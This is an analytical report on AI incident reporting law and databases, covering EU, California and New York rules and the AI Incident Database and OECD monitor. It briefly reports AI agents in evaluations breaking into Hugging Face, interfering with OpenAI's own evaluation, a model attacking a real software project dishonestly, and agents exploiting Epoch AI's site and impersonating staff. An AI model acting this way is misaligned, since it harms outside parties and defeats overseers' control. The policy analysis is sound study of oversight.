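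Using several reporting channels is appealing because each can make up for a weakness in another. Suppose a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself. His parents could report what they found on his phone, and the company would then have a duty to report what its logs contain. An engineer who had noticed the same behaviour in testing could report it before anyone was hurt. If the company's report left out the worst messages, the parents' report would reveal the omission.

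That works only if somebody connects the three reports. Otherwise a simple count would record three incidents, as can happen in MAUDE. In a combined system, the authority would need to assign a shared case number so that investigators could compare the accounts and researchers could count the event once.

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim treat whether reporting is mandatory as one of several choices in designing an incident reporting system for general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many tasks. Their framework also covers the system's purpose, who sends and receives reports, which kinds of incident count, whether harm must already have happened, whether reporters can be anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. They drew on reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries.

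A recipient with no power to punish, such as NASA, is likely to get more candid reports, but it can't order a company to fix anything. ASRS handles this by removing the names and passing information about urgent hazards to the FAA.

ASRS would not transfer easily to AI. It protects individuals from a regulator, whereas an engineer at an AI company probably has more to fear from the employer. The EU's aviation rule is a better model in that respect. Anonymity would also be weaker, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies with the most advanced models. A detailed report about one of those models could easily identify the company and perhaps the team. A waiver for companies would be risky unless it covered only inadvertent failures that they reported promptly. Otherwise a company could use a report to gain immunity for a decision it had made knowingly.

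Publication has risks too. The 23 experts who contributed to Pustozerova and colleagues' paper warned that reports about compromised AI agents could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system itself. A report that explains how an attack worked could help someone repeat it, so an authority may need to delay publishing technical details until companies have fixed the weakness.

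### Burden and over-reporting

The strongest practical objection to compulsory reporting is that nobody may have time to read the reports. Spending five minutes on each of the 2.89 million device records from 2025 would take about 140 full-time FDA staff, not counting any follow-up. Over-reporting, like Amazon's million retracted reports, adds to this work.

Software could do much of the first reading, and a regulator doesn't need a person to study every repeat report of the same problem, such as a blocked tube. The FDA's current mix of individual reports and public summaries is therefore a reasonable compromise. A regulator could also charge companies for processing reports they later withdraw, which would give them a reason to check before filing.

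Summaries are less suitable for AI failures that nobody yet understands. If a skin cancer program gave 500 false alarms, a summary by brand, model and type of problem would include the number, but not the fact that most of the patients were pale or that the errors began after a software update. Companies that file summaries for AI products should at least have to break down the total by software version and keep the individual records for the regulator to inspect.

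## New reporting duties for AI developers

Most of the rules described so far govern devices, vehicles or platforms and cover AI only where it is part of one. Four newer duties apply to AI as such, two from the EU AI Act and one each from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In December 2026, only Article 55 of the EU act and SB 53 had much practical effect.

| Duty | Who must report | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
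|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Formally applies, but no system counts as high-risk until December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | In force since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
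| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents as such.

### A European duty with nothing to report on yet

Article 73 should eventually cover the most companies. It applies to high-risk systems, which include AI that selects job applicants, assesses credit or helps run critical infrastructure, as well as AI in regulated products such as toys. A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

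The European Commission's *Article 73*, the amended text on its AI Act website, requires the provider to report an incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The provider must normally do this within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died and 2 if critical infrastructure is disrupted or the infringement is widespread. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

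These deadlines run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If a university discovers that its admissions software has been unlawfully rejecting disabled applicants, the deadline could start running before the software company has heard anything. Providers would therefore have a strong reason to make sure customers tell them about failures. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes draft guidance under which the deployer must take over the reporting if the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours. The rejected applicants have no duty to report and may never learn that software was involved.

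The provider then investigates its own system. It has to inform the authorities before making any change that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, so it can't install a fix that removes evidence without telling them.

For AI medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires reports of injuries. Article 73 reports will therefore include almost no injuries to patients from medical AI, even if many occur.

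There should be no Article 73 reports to count yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the EU's rules for high-risk systems in July 2026, citing delays in technical standards and national supervision. The amendment did not change Article 73, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, the rules that classify systems as high-risk start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until then, providers seem to have no systems they must report on.

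The postponement will also affect the record after 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that high-risk systems already on the market by December 2027 will have to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could apparently still be using a credit-scoring program from 2026 in 2029 without anyone having to report its failures. Failures of a newer competing program would have to be reported, so a researcher comparing the two would find incidents only for the newer one.

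### What is already in force in the EU

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could affect very large numbers of people. National Law Review confirms that the postponement did not change the duties for these models. Their providers must report serious incidents, and the measures they take in response, to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

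The duty was hard to enforce in its first year because the power to fine these providers started only on 2 August 2026. Both incidents discussed below took place in July 2026.

Article 55 doesn't cover deployers. Suppose an insurer builds a claims assistant on another company's model, and the assistant starts giving customers dangerous medical advice. The insurer would probably hear about it first, but Article 55 doesn't require it to tell anyone. Customers can complain to the authorities if they think a company has broken the Act, and the AI Office can use its powers in response to a complaint. But a customer who gets a bad answer would also have to suspect that a company broke the law.

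Under the 2026 amendments, a provider will generally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority if its high-risk system runs on its own general-purpose model or is part of a very large online platform. The AI Office must then inform the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. Under Article 73, the report would have gone directly to the country where people were harmed, which may be a different one.

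Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody is required to combine or publish the reports made under the two articles. Even a complete set of reports might therefore add nothing to the safety record that outside researchers can consult.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or have started to. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

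- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.

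A risk is catastrophic only if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager to harm himself would probably fall outside the definition, unless his family could argue that the developer had lost control of it.

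New York uses the same definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of the state's act tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The final version therefore covers some events that a law based on large-scale harm would miss.

The two states count their reporting deadlines from different points. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the critical safety incident, so a company still debating whether an event qualifies could argue that it has not discovered one yet. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours can also begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This is much closer to the road safety regulator's idea of notice, and California would do well to adopt it.

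Smaller companies have weaker duties or none. In both states, the fines for failing to report apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company it can fine. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California encourages but doesn't require developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the computing threshold. Companies that only use somebody else's model have no duty to report in either state.

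New York and California may also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California would not, so California's office could receive fewer reports.

### What stays confidential

The public can't obtain California's incident reports through records requests. The state may share them with legislators, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. CalMatters (2025) warns that even those recipients may see redacted versions, because companies can claim that details are trade secrets. The legislature defended the exemption by arguing that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold the details of an unfixed flaw, but a weak reason to withhold the company's name and the date forever.

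From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and governor a yearly summary of combined, anonymised information. New York's equivalent starts in 2028. No official summary was due by December 2026, and nobody outside government can tell from the state's records whether any developer has filed a report. If the first summary lists three incidents, readers may not be able to tell whether they involved one company or several.

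Developers can publish their own incidents, but CalMatters reports that only three of 13 AI companies in a transparency study did so regularly.

### California's channel for the public

Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same online portal as developers. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a page about the law from California's emergency office (Cal OES), says they can do so confidentially. Neither Article 55 nor Article 73 creates anything similar.

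Anyone can use the channel, but it suits very few people. A report must include the date, a short description of the event, whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. Somebody at the developer could identify the model responsible and explain how the event fitted a definition that depends on catastrophic risk, but a person whose computer an AI agent had attacked usually couldn't.

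The state must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. The yearly summary covers incidents that the office has reviewed. If staff do not review the public's reports, the incidents they describe will be missing even from the anonymised totals, and the record will consist of what developers chose or were required to say about themselves. New York's act has the same two provisions.

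A shorter public form could leave the legal classification to the state. The office could then require the developer to respond when several reports describe the same thing.

### Employees who report

An employee may know about an incident that the company has decided not to report. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees for disclosing a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger or breach exists, but doesn't need proof, and contracts can't override this protection.

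An employee who sues must show that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for disclosures and give the employee monthly updates on any investigation. Directors and officers, except any the employee has accused, receive the disclosures every quarter.

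An internal report could also help start the 15-day period, since a company can hardly claim not to have discovered an incident that its safety engineer has described in writing.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A customer support worker who notices a dangerous pattern would usually have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law covers reports of legal violations, and much alarming behaviour by an AI model doesn't violate any law.

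The act also protects disclosures only if they go to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or managers or colleagues with the power to address the problem. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or to the Office of Emergency Services, which collects incident reports. A safety engineer who used the office's public portal might therefore not have the act's specific protection.

Outside evaluators have even less protection. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that organisations which test models for developers are not protected from retaliation for making a report or helping a government investigation. A developer could respond to an unwelcome report by ending the evaluator's contract or access. New York's act has no section on protecting employees.

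### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The following month, METR, an independent evaluator, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), which found that about 700 agents had taken part.

Two companies were in a position to notice the incident, because Hugging Face could see what reached its servers and OpenAI could see what its agents were doing. But OpenAI has described a separate event on 19 July in which five agents interfered with an evaluation on the company's own research computers (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*, 2026). That event had no outside victim to report it, so the public depended on OpenAI to disclose it.

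Knowing which company noticed the break-in first would show how well OpenAI's monitoring worked. The road safety regulator asked Waymo the same question about its school bus incidents. Neither California nor New York requires developers to state in their reports who noticed an incident first.

It is also uncertain whether California's law required a report. Unless the break-in injured someone or caused damage on a catastrophic scale, only the deception category could apply. The exception for tests designed to produce deception probably doesn't help OpenAI, because this evaluation was designed to measure hacking ability. But OpenAI could argue that the agents did not deceive the company itself, or that the event did not show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's own description of the break-in as a "warning shot" would weaken the second argument. The 19 July event fits the deception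 category better because its target was OpenAI's own evaluation.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already applied to models with systemic risk. Whether the break-in was a serious incident would depend on the harm it did, and serious harm to property seems the closest of the Act's categories.

If OpenAI had to report the incident to California, it had 15 days from discovering it. Any report would be confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the company met that deadline or considered itself exempt. California then sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A lawsuit may reveal much more than an incident report, because a court can order a company to produce documents, while SB 53 requires only a short statement.

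### The UK institute's test

In the second case, also from July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating it. The institute says no harm resulted. In October 2026, the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*.

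The institute, rather than the developer, ran this test, so it could replay the scenario and study the model's behaviour without relying on Anthropic's account. The maintainer of the affected project had a third view of the event but no access to the test records.

None of the three AI laws seems to have required a report. The UK has no such law, New York's had not yet taken effect, and the EU's covers only incidents that cause harm. California's fourth category covers deception without harm, but only when a model deceives its own developer, and this model attacked outsiders who had nothing to do with the test. The reporting laws apparently left the institute and Anthropic to decide whether to disclose the attack.

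The institute had chosen the test conditions, including internet access and disabled safeguards, and Anthropic had trained the model, so each had an incentive to put most of the blame on the other. Yet Anthropic called its own model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", and the institute named the incident after itself in the title of its report. Their candour is encouraging, but both had decided to publish, so we can't infer anything from it about organisations that decide not to.

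### Who should explain a failure

Developers argue that they have to investigate these events because only they hold the necessary records, which is mostly true. Hugging Face's own records could hardly have shown how many agents took part or what they were trying to achieve. Sidhu and colleagues list what an investigator needs, including the actions an agent took, changes to its instructions and permissions, and the company's approvals and safeguards. A developer can also start work within hours, while an outsider first has to learn how the system is set up.

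But developers shouldn't be the only ones to interpret the evidence just because they hold it. Cruise had video of its car dragging a pedestrian but filed a report that omitted the dragging. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report, so it could leave a misleading first version uncorrected. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but an official with a short description and no logs would struggle to spot one.

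Sidhu and colleagues also argue that no single organisation can see every sign of harm. When a failure's effects are spread across many people, the developer's logs may look normal, and detection may depend on reports from those affected. So the logs are incomplete too, even when the developer reports their contents honestly.

Privacy is the usual reason for keeping outsiders away from logs, but it is a much weaker reason in these two cases than for people's conversations with a chatbot. Both events took place during tests, so most of the records describe what AI agents did. The logs may still contain the victims' data or details that would help an attacker. That is a reason to restrict who reads them and what those readers publish, but it doesn't justify leaving the developer as the only reader.

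METR's investigation shows that an outside organisation can produce an account within weeks. Its counts of agents suggest it had access to OpenAI's records. But none of the three laws gives an organisation like METR a right to that access, and an investigator that relies on a company's permission has a reason to avoid offending the company. A regulator could remove much of that pressure by appointing the investigator.

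The EU has gone furthest in this direction. For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can now inspect premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, appoint independent experts and order a company to explain its system. It can also order the company to keep data, since logs may otherwise disappear before anyone asks for them. The Office can use these powers even if the company hasn't filed a report.

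California could get much of the same benefit with modest changes. It could require developers to say how they learned of an incident, correct reports that turn out to be wrong, and preserve the logs until the state decides whether to appoint someone to read them. Critical safety incidents should be rare enough that this would be a small burden. The developer would still write the first account, since it usually knows the most in the first few days, but it would know that someone else might read the same logs.

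## Journalists, researchers and volunteers as reporters

The new AI laws require developers to report incidents but leave most of their reports unpublished. For now, the public record of AI incidents depends mainly on people who have no duty to report. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that proposed a combined reporting system, calls reports from the public, journalists and watchdog organisations "citizen reporting". Usually a journalist writes about an event first, then a volunteer or a computer program enters the article in a database.

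### How volunteers fill the AI Incident Database

The compilers of the AI Incident Database started with a series of Google searches and read the promising results on the first three pages. Anyone can now send in a source, usually a news article but sometimes a court document, an academic paper or a social media post. The contributor gives the source's web address, author, dates and full text, and the incident's number if it is already in the database.

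An editor then decides whether the source describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system and adequate evidence. The event must involve harm or a credible near miss that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as a near miss, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. A chatbot's wrong answer doesn't count if nobody relied on it.

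Editors put every source about the same event under one incident number. If a local newspaper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the article and the regulator's notice share a number. MAUDE, by contrast, keeps a separate record for each filer. The editors don't rule on whether an allegation is true, so they use words such as "allegedly" unless the company has admitted the event or a court or regulator has made a finding.

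In mid-November 2026, the highest incident number on the AI Incident Database home page was 1828. The database may hold slightly fewer incidents than that, because editors retire a number when they find a duplicate. It had just over 750 in September 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

### A small group of contributors

By spring 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions. Mengesha and colleagues, who include McGregor, report that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of them, or 84%. An unknown number of anonymous people sent the rest. Most contributors passed on news they happened to read, though some set up keyword alerts or used translation software to cover other languages.

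*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the seven busiest of those 123 people had reported more than 70% of all the incidents. Sidhu and colleagues note that the database runs a leaderboard to encourage more submissions. Experienced contributors may also have had their reports processed sooner. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023) found that most of the complete reports in the queue were one or two weeks old, while many bare links had been there for one or two years.

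A small group of regular reporters can learn the rules and search where casual readers wouldn't, but their interests then shape the record. For example, after seeing reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press, working backwards in time (*AI Incident Roundup*, 2026). At least 15 of the 148 incidents the database added from May to July 2026 came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people.

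Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The Kosovo entries are better evidence of how much the database had been missing. Local journalists had already reported these events, but media abroad had given the events little or no attention. A similar search in other small countries might well turn up just as many incidents.

### How software fills the OECD monitor

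The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-tracking service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them by the event they cover. About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news.

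The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. If one article describes actual harm and two describe only possible harm, the event is labelled a hazard, even if the journalist who reported actual harm was right. Another model summarises three of the articles and compares the summary with the ten most similar entries to determine whether they belong together.

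The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event. This is a serious weakness because news about AI failures often arrives late. Abraham and colleagues found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for the 75 automated vehicle incidents they took from the AI Incident Database. A crash could therefore produce one entry in the monitor when it happens, another when a victim's family sues and a third when investigators publish their findings.

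Some duplicates have other causes. On 12 September 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had one entry about AI executives calling for slower development and another about Anthropic and OpenAI agreeing to slow down. Both apparently covered the same announcement, and neither involved any harm. The monitor also logged a bank executive's warning about job cuts as a hazard. The software can make the opposite mistake by merging separate events, as in an entry dated 4 September that combined the break-in at Hugging Face with a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

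These errors matter when researchers count cases. Mengesha and colleagues had to review 77 matching entries to find the monitor's three US cases of chatbot-related suicide or self-harm in 2025.

Automation makes the OECD's monitor faster. It had listed a Taiwanese romance scam that used voice-changing software by mid-September 2026. The AI Incident Database added the same scam in mid-November, from an article dated 2 September.

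The monitor's size is known only approximately, because two copies of its page from mid-September give totals of about 17,629 and 17,048 incidents and hazards. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries in the spring, more than a third of which were hazards. The monitor is nearly ten times the size of the AI Incident Database, but so many of its entries are hazards, duplicates or speeches that it does not necessarily contain ten times as many harms.

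Other public collections are smaller or depend on these two. The AIAAIC Repository, which also covers controversies such as misleading marketing, had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025). MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to reclassify incidents from the AI Incident Database. Its charts can show patterns in that database but can't independently confirm them.

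### Independent reporters, unrepresentative reports

A reporter is independent if they don't share the company's interest in how an event looks. For example, a newspaper can publish a family's account of a chatbot's conversations with their son even if the developer disputes it.

But even independent journalists may rely on a source with a stake in the story. The OECD monitor has entries from 10 and 11 September 2026 about hostile groups misusing Anthropic's Claude, and both appear to come from a single report by Anthropic. Journalists could write freely about the cases in it, but the company had decided which ones to disclose. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to check whether a source is the developer, the harmed party, a regulator or somebody else. They point out that an institution's documents can be authoritative about what it did but written to protect it when they describe who was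 responsible.

Independent reporters can also produce an unrepresentative record. Journalists look for events that will interest their readers, and distance has a large effect on their interest. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites a 2007 finding that a disaster in Africa needs 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get equal coverage in US media. That ratio won't apply directly to AI failures, but AI incident databases depend on many of the same news organisations.

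Researchers who use the databases describe a similar imbalance. Mengesha and colleagues write that the databases tend to over-represent dramatic events reported in English. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* reports that most incidents in the AI Incident Database involve systems developed by American companies. Some of this imbalance may reflect a real difference in incidents, because American companies develop and operate so much of the world's AI. *Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. ChatGPT's enormous number of users or its fame could explain that.

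Language also limits the research on bias. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage of AI risks in six countries, including India and South Africa, but relied mainly on articles in English. Stories that appeared only in Hindi or Zulu would have been missing from both the comparison and the databases.

Many stories also need a victim who is able and willing to speak. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children from the OECD monitor, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database. Journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms reported all of them, and none included a child's own account. The researchers also expect slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, to be undercounted because they rarely produce a single event to report.

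Reporters must also be able to see that AI was involved. In 2026 the AI Incident Database added a case from June 2021, in which a woman in Maryland was allegedly wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition system produced a lead. Someone who is wrongly arrested knows it immediately but may not learn for years that software was involved.

Mengesha and colleagues contrast a biased credit score with an English-language chatbot scandal, and all these obstacles apply to the credit score. A rejected borrower has only a refusal, which might have been correct, whereas the chatbot's user has a screenshot, a date and perhaps a large following.

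Suppose an academic obtained the lender's data and proved that its software wrongly penalised certain postcodes. Atherton and McGregor's guide classifies a study that finds a pattern without identifying particular cases as an "issue", so it would not add to the incident count. Yet it could be much better evidence of harm than a news story about one chatbot conversation. The rule keeps the database focused on events, but it also excludes the audits best able to detect hidden bias.

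### What outsiders find

Despite these gaps, outsiders often find what companies have not disclosed or regulators have overlooked. Journalists found the FDA's hidden stapler reports, and the Pisa teams found the platforms' contradictory records.

Courts are another useful source, because their documents are often public and the opposing side has a reason to check them. On 9 April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion that contained AI-generated legal errors. None of the AI reporting laws covers a mistake like this. The case entered the AI Incident Database in the same three-month batch as at least eight others involving AI errors in legal proceedings.

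Lawyers may appear so often because their AI errors are easier to discover, even if they are no more careless than other users. A judge can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist, whereas an invented source in a company's internal memo may never be noticed. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor, which would make it less dependent on journalists but could also increase the share of its records that involve litigation.

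Security researchers can find a weakness before anyone exploits it. In September 2026 the OECD monitor listed a demonstration that AI assistants could use a flaw in Georgia's voting equipment to match voters to their ballots. The monitor classed this as an incident, but the AI Incident Database would normally exclude a demonstration that harmed nobody.

Outside reporters are sometimes the targets of the incidents they report. In November 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a report about AI agents that had tried to exploit its website and had impersonated its staff. Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models for safety, was running the agents as part of its evaluations. Epoch describes three events in late October, the first of which took place without its approval or any warning.

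Epoch knew what the agents had done to its website and employees, and could publish that without waiting for Trajectory or a model developer. But it relied on Trajectory's statement that the agents were publicly available frontier models and had not verified which ones, so it did not name the models or their developers. A researcher who ranks developers by their number of incidents could not attribute this one to any developer from Epoch's report.

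### Media attention and the lower bound

If journalists decide which events become known, a rising number of incidents may show only that AI has become more newsworthy. The OECD, which calls its monitor an "automated media discourse monitor", says AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. A theme's share could fall even as the harm grew, because journalists were writing more about something else.

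The AI Incident Database's totals also depend on how much time its editors have and what they choose to research. According to Atherton, it added 108 incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026, or 36 a month. From August to mid-November 2026, it added about 60 a month. The increase could reflect more harm, more news coverage, more editorial work or some combination.

Journalists may then treat the database as evidence of a trend. Abraham and colleagues describe a post on the database's blog stating that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a story about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a "study".

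The objection is therefore right about trends and about comparisons between countries or companies. Defenders of these databases reply that the records set a lower bound, because the true amount of harm can't be smaller than the amount recorded. Mengesha and colleagues think under-reporting is so widespread that even a database with some duplicates gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm.

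That reply works only if the entries describe separate events in which harm occurred. The 77 entries about chatbots and self-harm would have badly overstated the minimum if nobody had checked them. Even a correct minimum can be of little use, because three cases prove that the problem exists but give almost no idea of its scale. A minimum is more informative when most events of a kind reach the news, as fatal robotaxi crashes probably do.

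The databases also preserve details that a company's total leaves out, such as what a chatbot wrote or how a scam persuaded its victim. The AI Incident Database does this best, because editors keep the text of each source and attach later lawsuits and investigations to the same incident. The OECD monitor is less reliable for following a story because its software writes the summary when it creates the entry. A correction published a week later may appear as a separate event and leave the original summary uncorrected.

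## Estimating what the reports leave out

To get from a minimum to an estimate of the real total, researchers need two figures that a list of incidents doesn't contain: how much people used the product, and how likely anyone was to report a harm when it happened. A simple relation connects them to the number of reports a researcher should expect:

reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability

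Manufacturers, hospitals and patients each have their own reporting probability, so researchers do the multiplication separately for each group and add the results. Each probability covers every stage at which an event can drop out of the record.

Suppose AI software reads a million scans a year and makes a harmful error on one in every 10,000, or 100 errors a year. If manufacturers report 20% of the errors, hospitals 8% and patients 2%, the record will hold 30 reports, or 0.3 per error. (An error that two of them report counts twice.) If there are 60 reports the next year, at least three explanations could account for the increase.

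| Explanation | Scans | Harmful errors | Reports per error | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Use doubled | 2 million | 200 | 0.3 | 60 |
| Danger doubled | 1 million | 200 | 0.3 | 60 |
| Willingness to report doubled | 1 million | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |

The count is 60 whether the software became twice as dangerous or people became twice as willing to report errors. A regulator should investigate the software in the first case and might be pleased in the second. The total would also be 60 if a news story led patients to report 32% of the errors instead of 2% and no other group changed. Changes can also cancel out. If use doubled and the software became twice as dangerous, but people became less willing to report, the count might not change.

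### When a trend can be trusted

Researchers rarely know the reporting probability, but they can sometimes compare two years without it. If people report the same share of harms in both years, that share cancels out when researchers divide one year's count by the other's. In that case, if reports double while use triples, harm per use has fallen by a third.

*A simple classification of AI incident trajectories* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this idea. The paper is an April draft of the framework that describes the reporting funnel. In its classification, a type of harm is "escalating" if both exposure and harm per unit of exposure are rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per unit is falling. Two other categories cover falling exposure.

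The method was tried on robotaxis and similar vehicles, using crash reports to NHTSA. The draft and a later version both give the verdict "mitigating", but their numbers are quite different.

| | Crash reports, 2024 and 2025 | Miles, 2024 and 2025 | Reports per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| April draft | 526 and 975 | 78 million and 156 million | 6.7, then 6.3 |
| Later version | 537 and 1,021 | 57 million and 187 million | 9.4, then 5.4 |

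The rate fell by 7% in the draft and by 42% in the later version, a difference due mainly to the mileage figure. No official figure exists, so the researchers combined an industry association's estimates with Waymo's announcements.

The reporting probability also changed partway through the comparison, because from June 2025 NHTSA no longer required companies to report many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the robotaxi. To explain the whole 42% fall, the new rule would have had to cut reports per mile by roughly three-quarters in the second half of the year. A cut of about 13% would explain the 7% fall. The later version puts the probability of "mitigating" at 91%, but that calculation allows for errors of only about 10% in the crash counts and doesn't include a change in the rules.

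Most AI products have no published measure of use as helpful as miles driven. Abraham and colleagues wanted to know whether deepfake incidents were rising faster than the use of deepfake tools, so they counted how many people had bookmarked eight such tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code. After adjusting for bookmarks and media attention, they found that the level of incidents jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. But people can bookmark a tool without using it, or use a commercial one that isn't on GitHub, so the accuracy of that date depends on how well bookmarks track use.

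### Robotaxis and human drivers

Comparing two groups in the same year is harder than following one group over time, because the two groups may not report the same share of their crashes. Robotaxi companies report almost all of their crashes, a larger share than human drivers report.

In an April 2026 comment to NHTSA, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), a research body that US insurers fund, said it had removed 25% of the unique crash records for highly automated vehicles. In those records, the event was not on a public road, a human was driving or there was no real crash. IIHS judged 78% of the rest to be milder than what people usually report to the police. Of every 100 original records, that leaves only 16 or 17 that can be fairly compared with police records of human drivers' crashes.

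The full study followed in July. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024, which described only 977 separate incidents. They then read the companies' descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They tried to ignore damage to the cars' expensive sensors, which a very light knock can break. Of 736 crashes, they answered yes for 80 and maybe for 79.

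The effect is clearest for Waymo, the only company that publishes its driverless mileage. Its cars covered about 50 million driverless miles in the period, in areas where human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| Waymo's driverless crashes | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before the test of severity | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
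| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

Dividing the number of Waymo's reports by its miles would have made its cars appear to crash nearly twice as often as human drivers do, because Waymo reported thoroughly.

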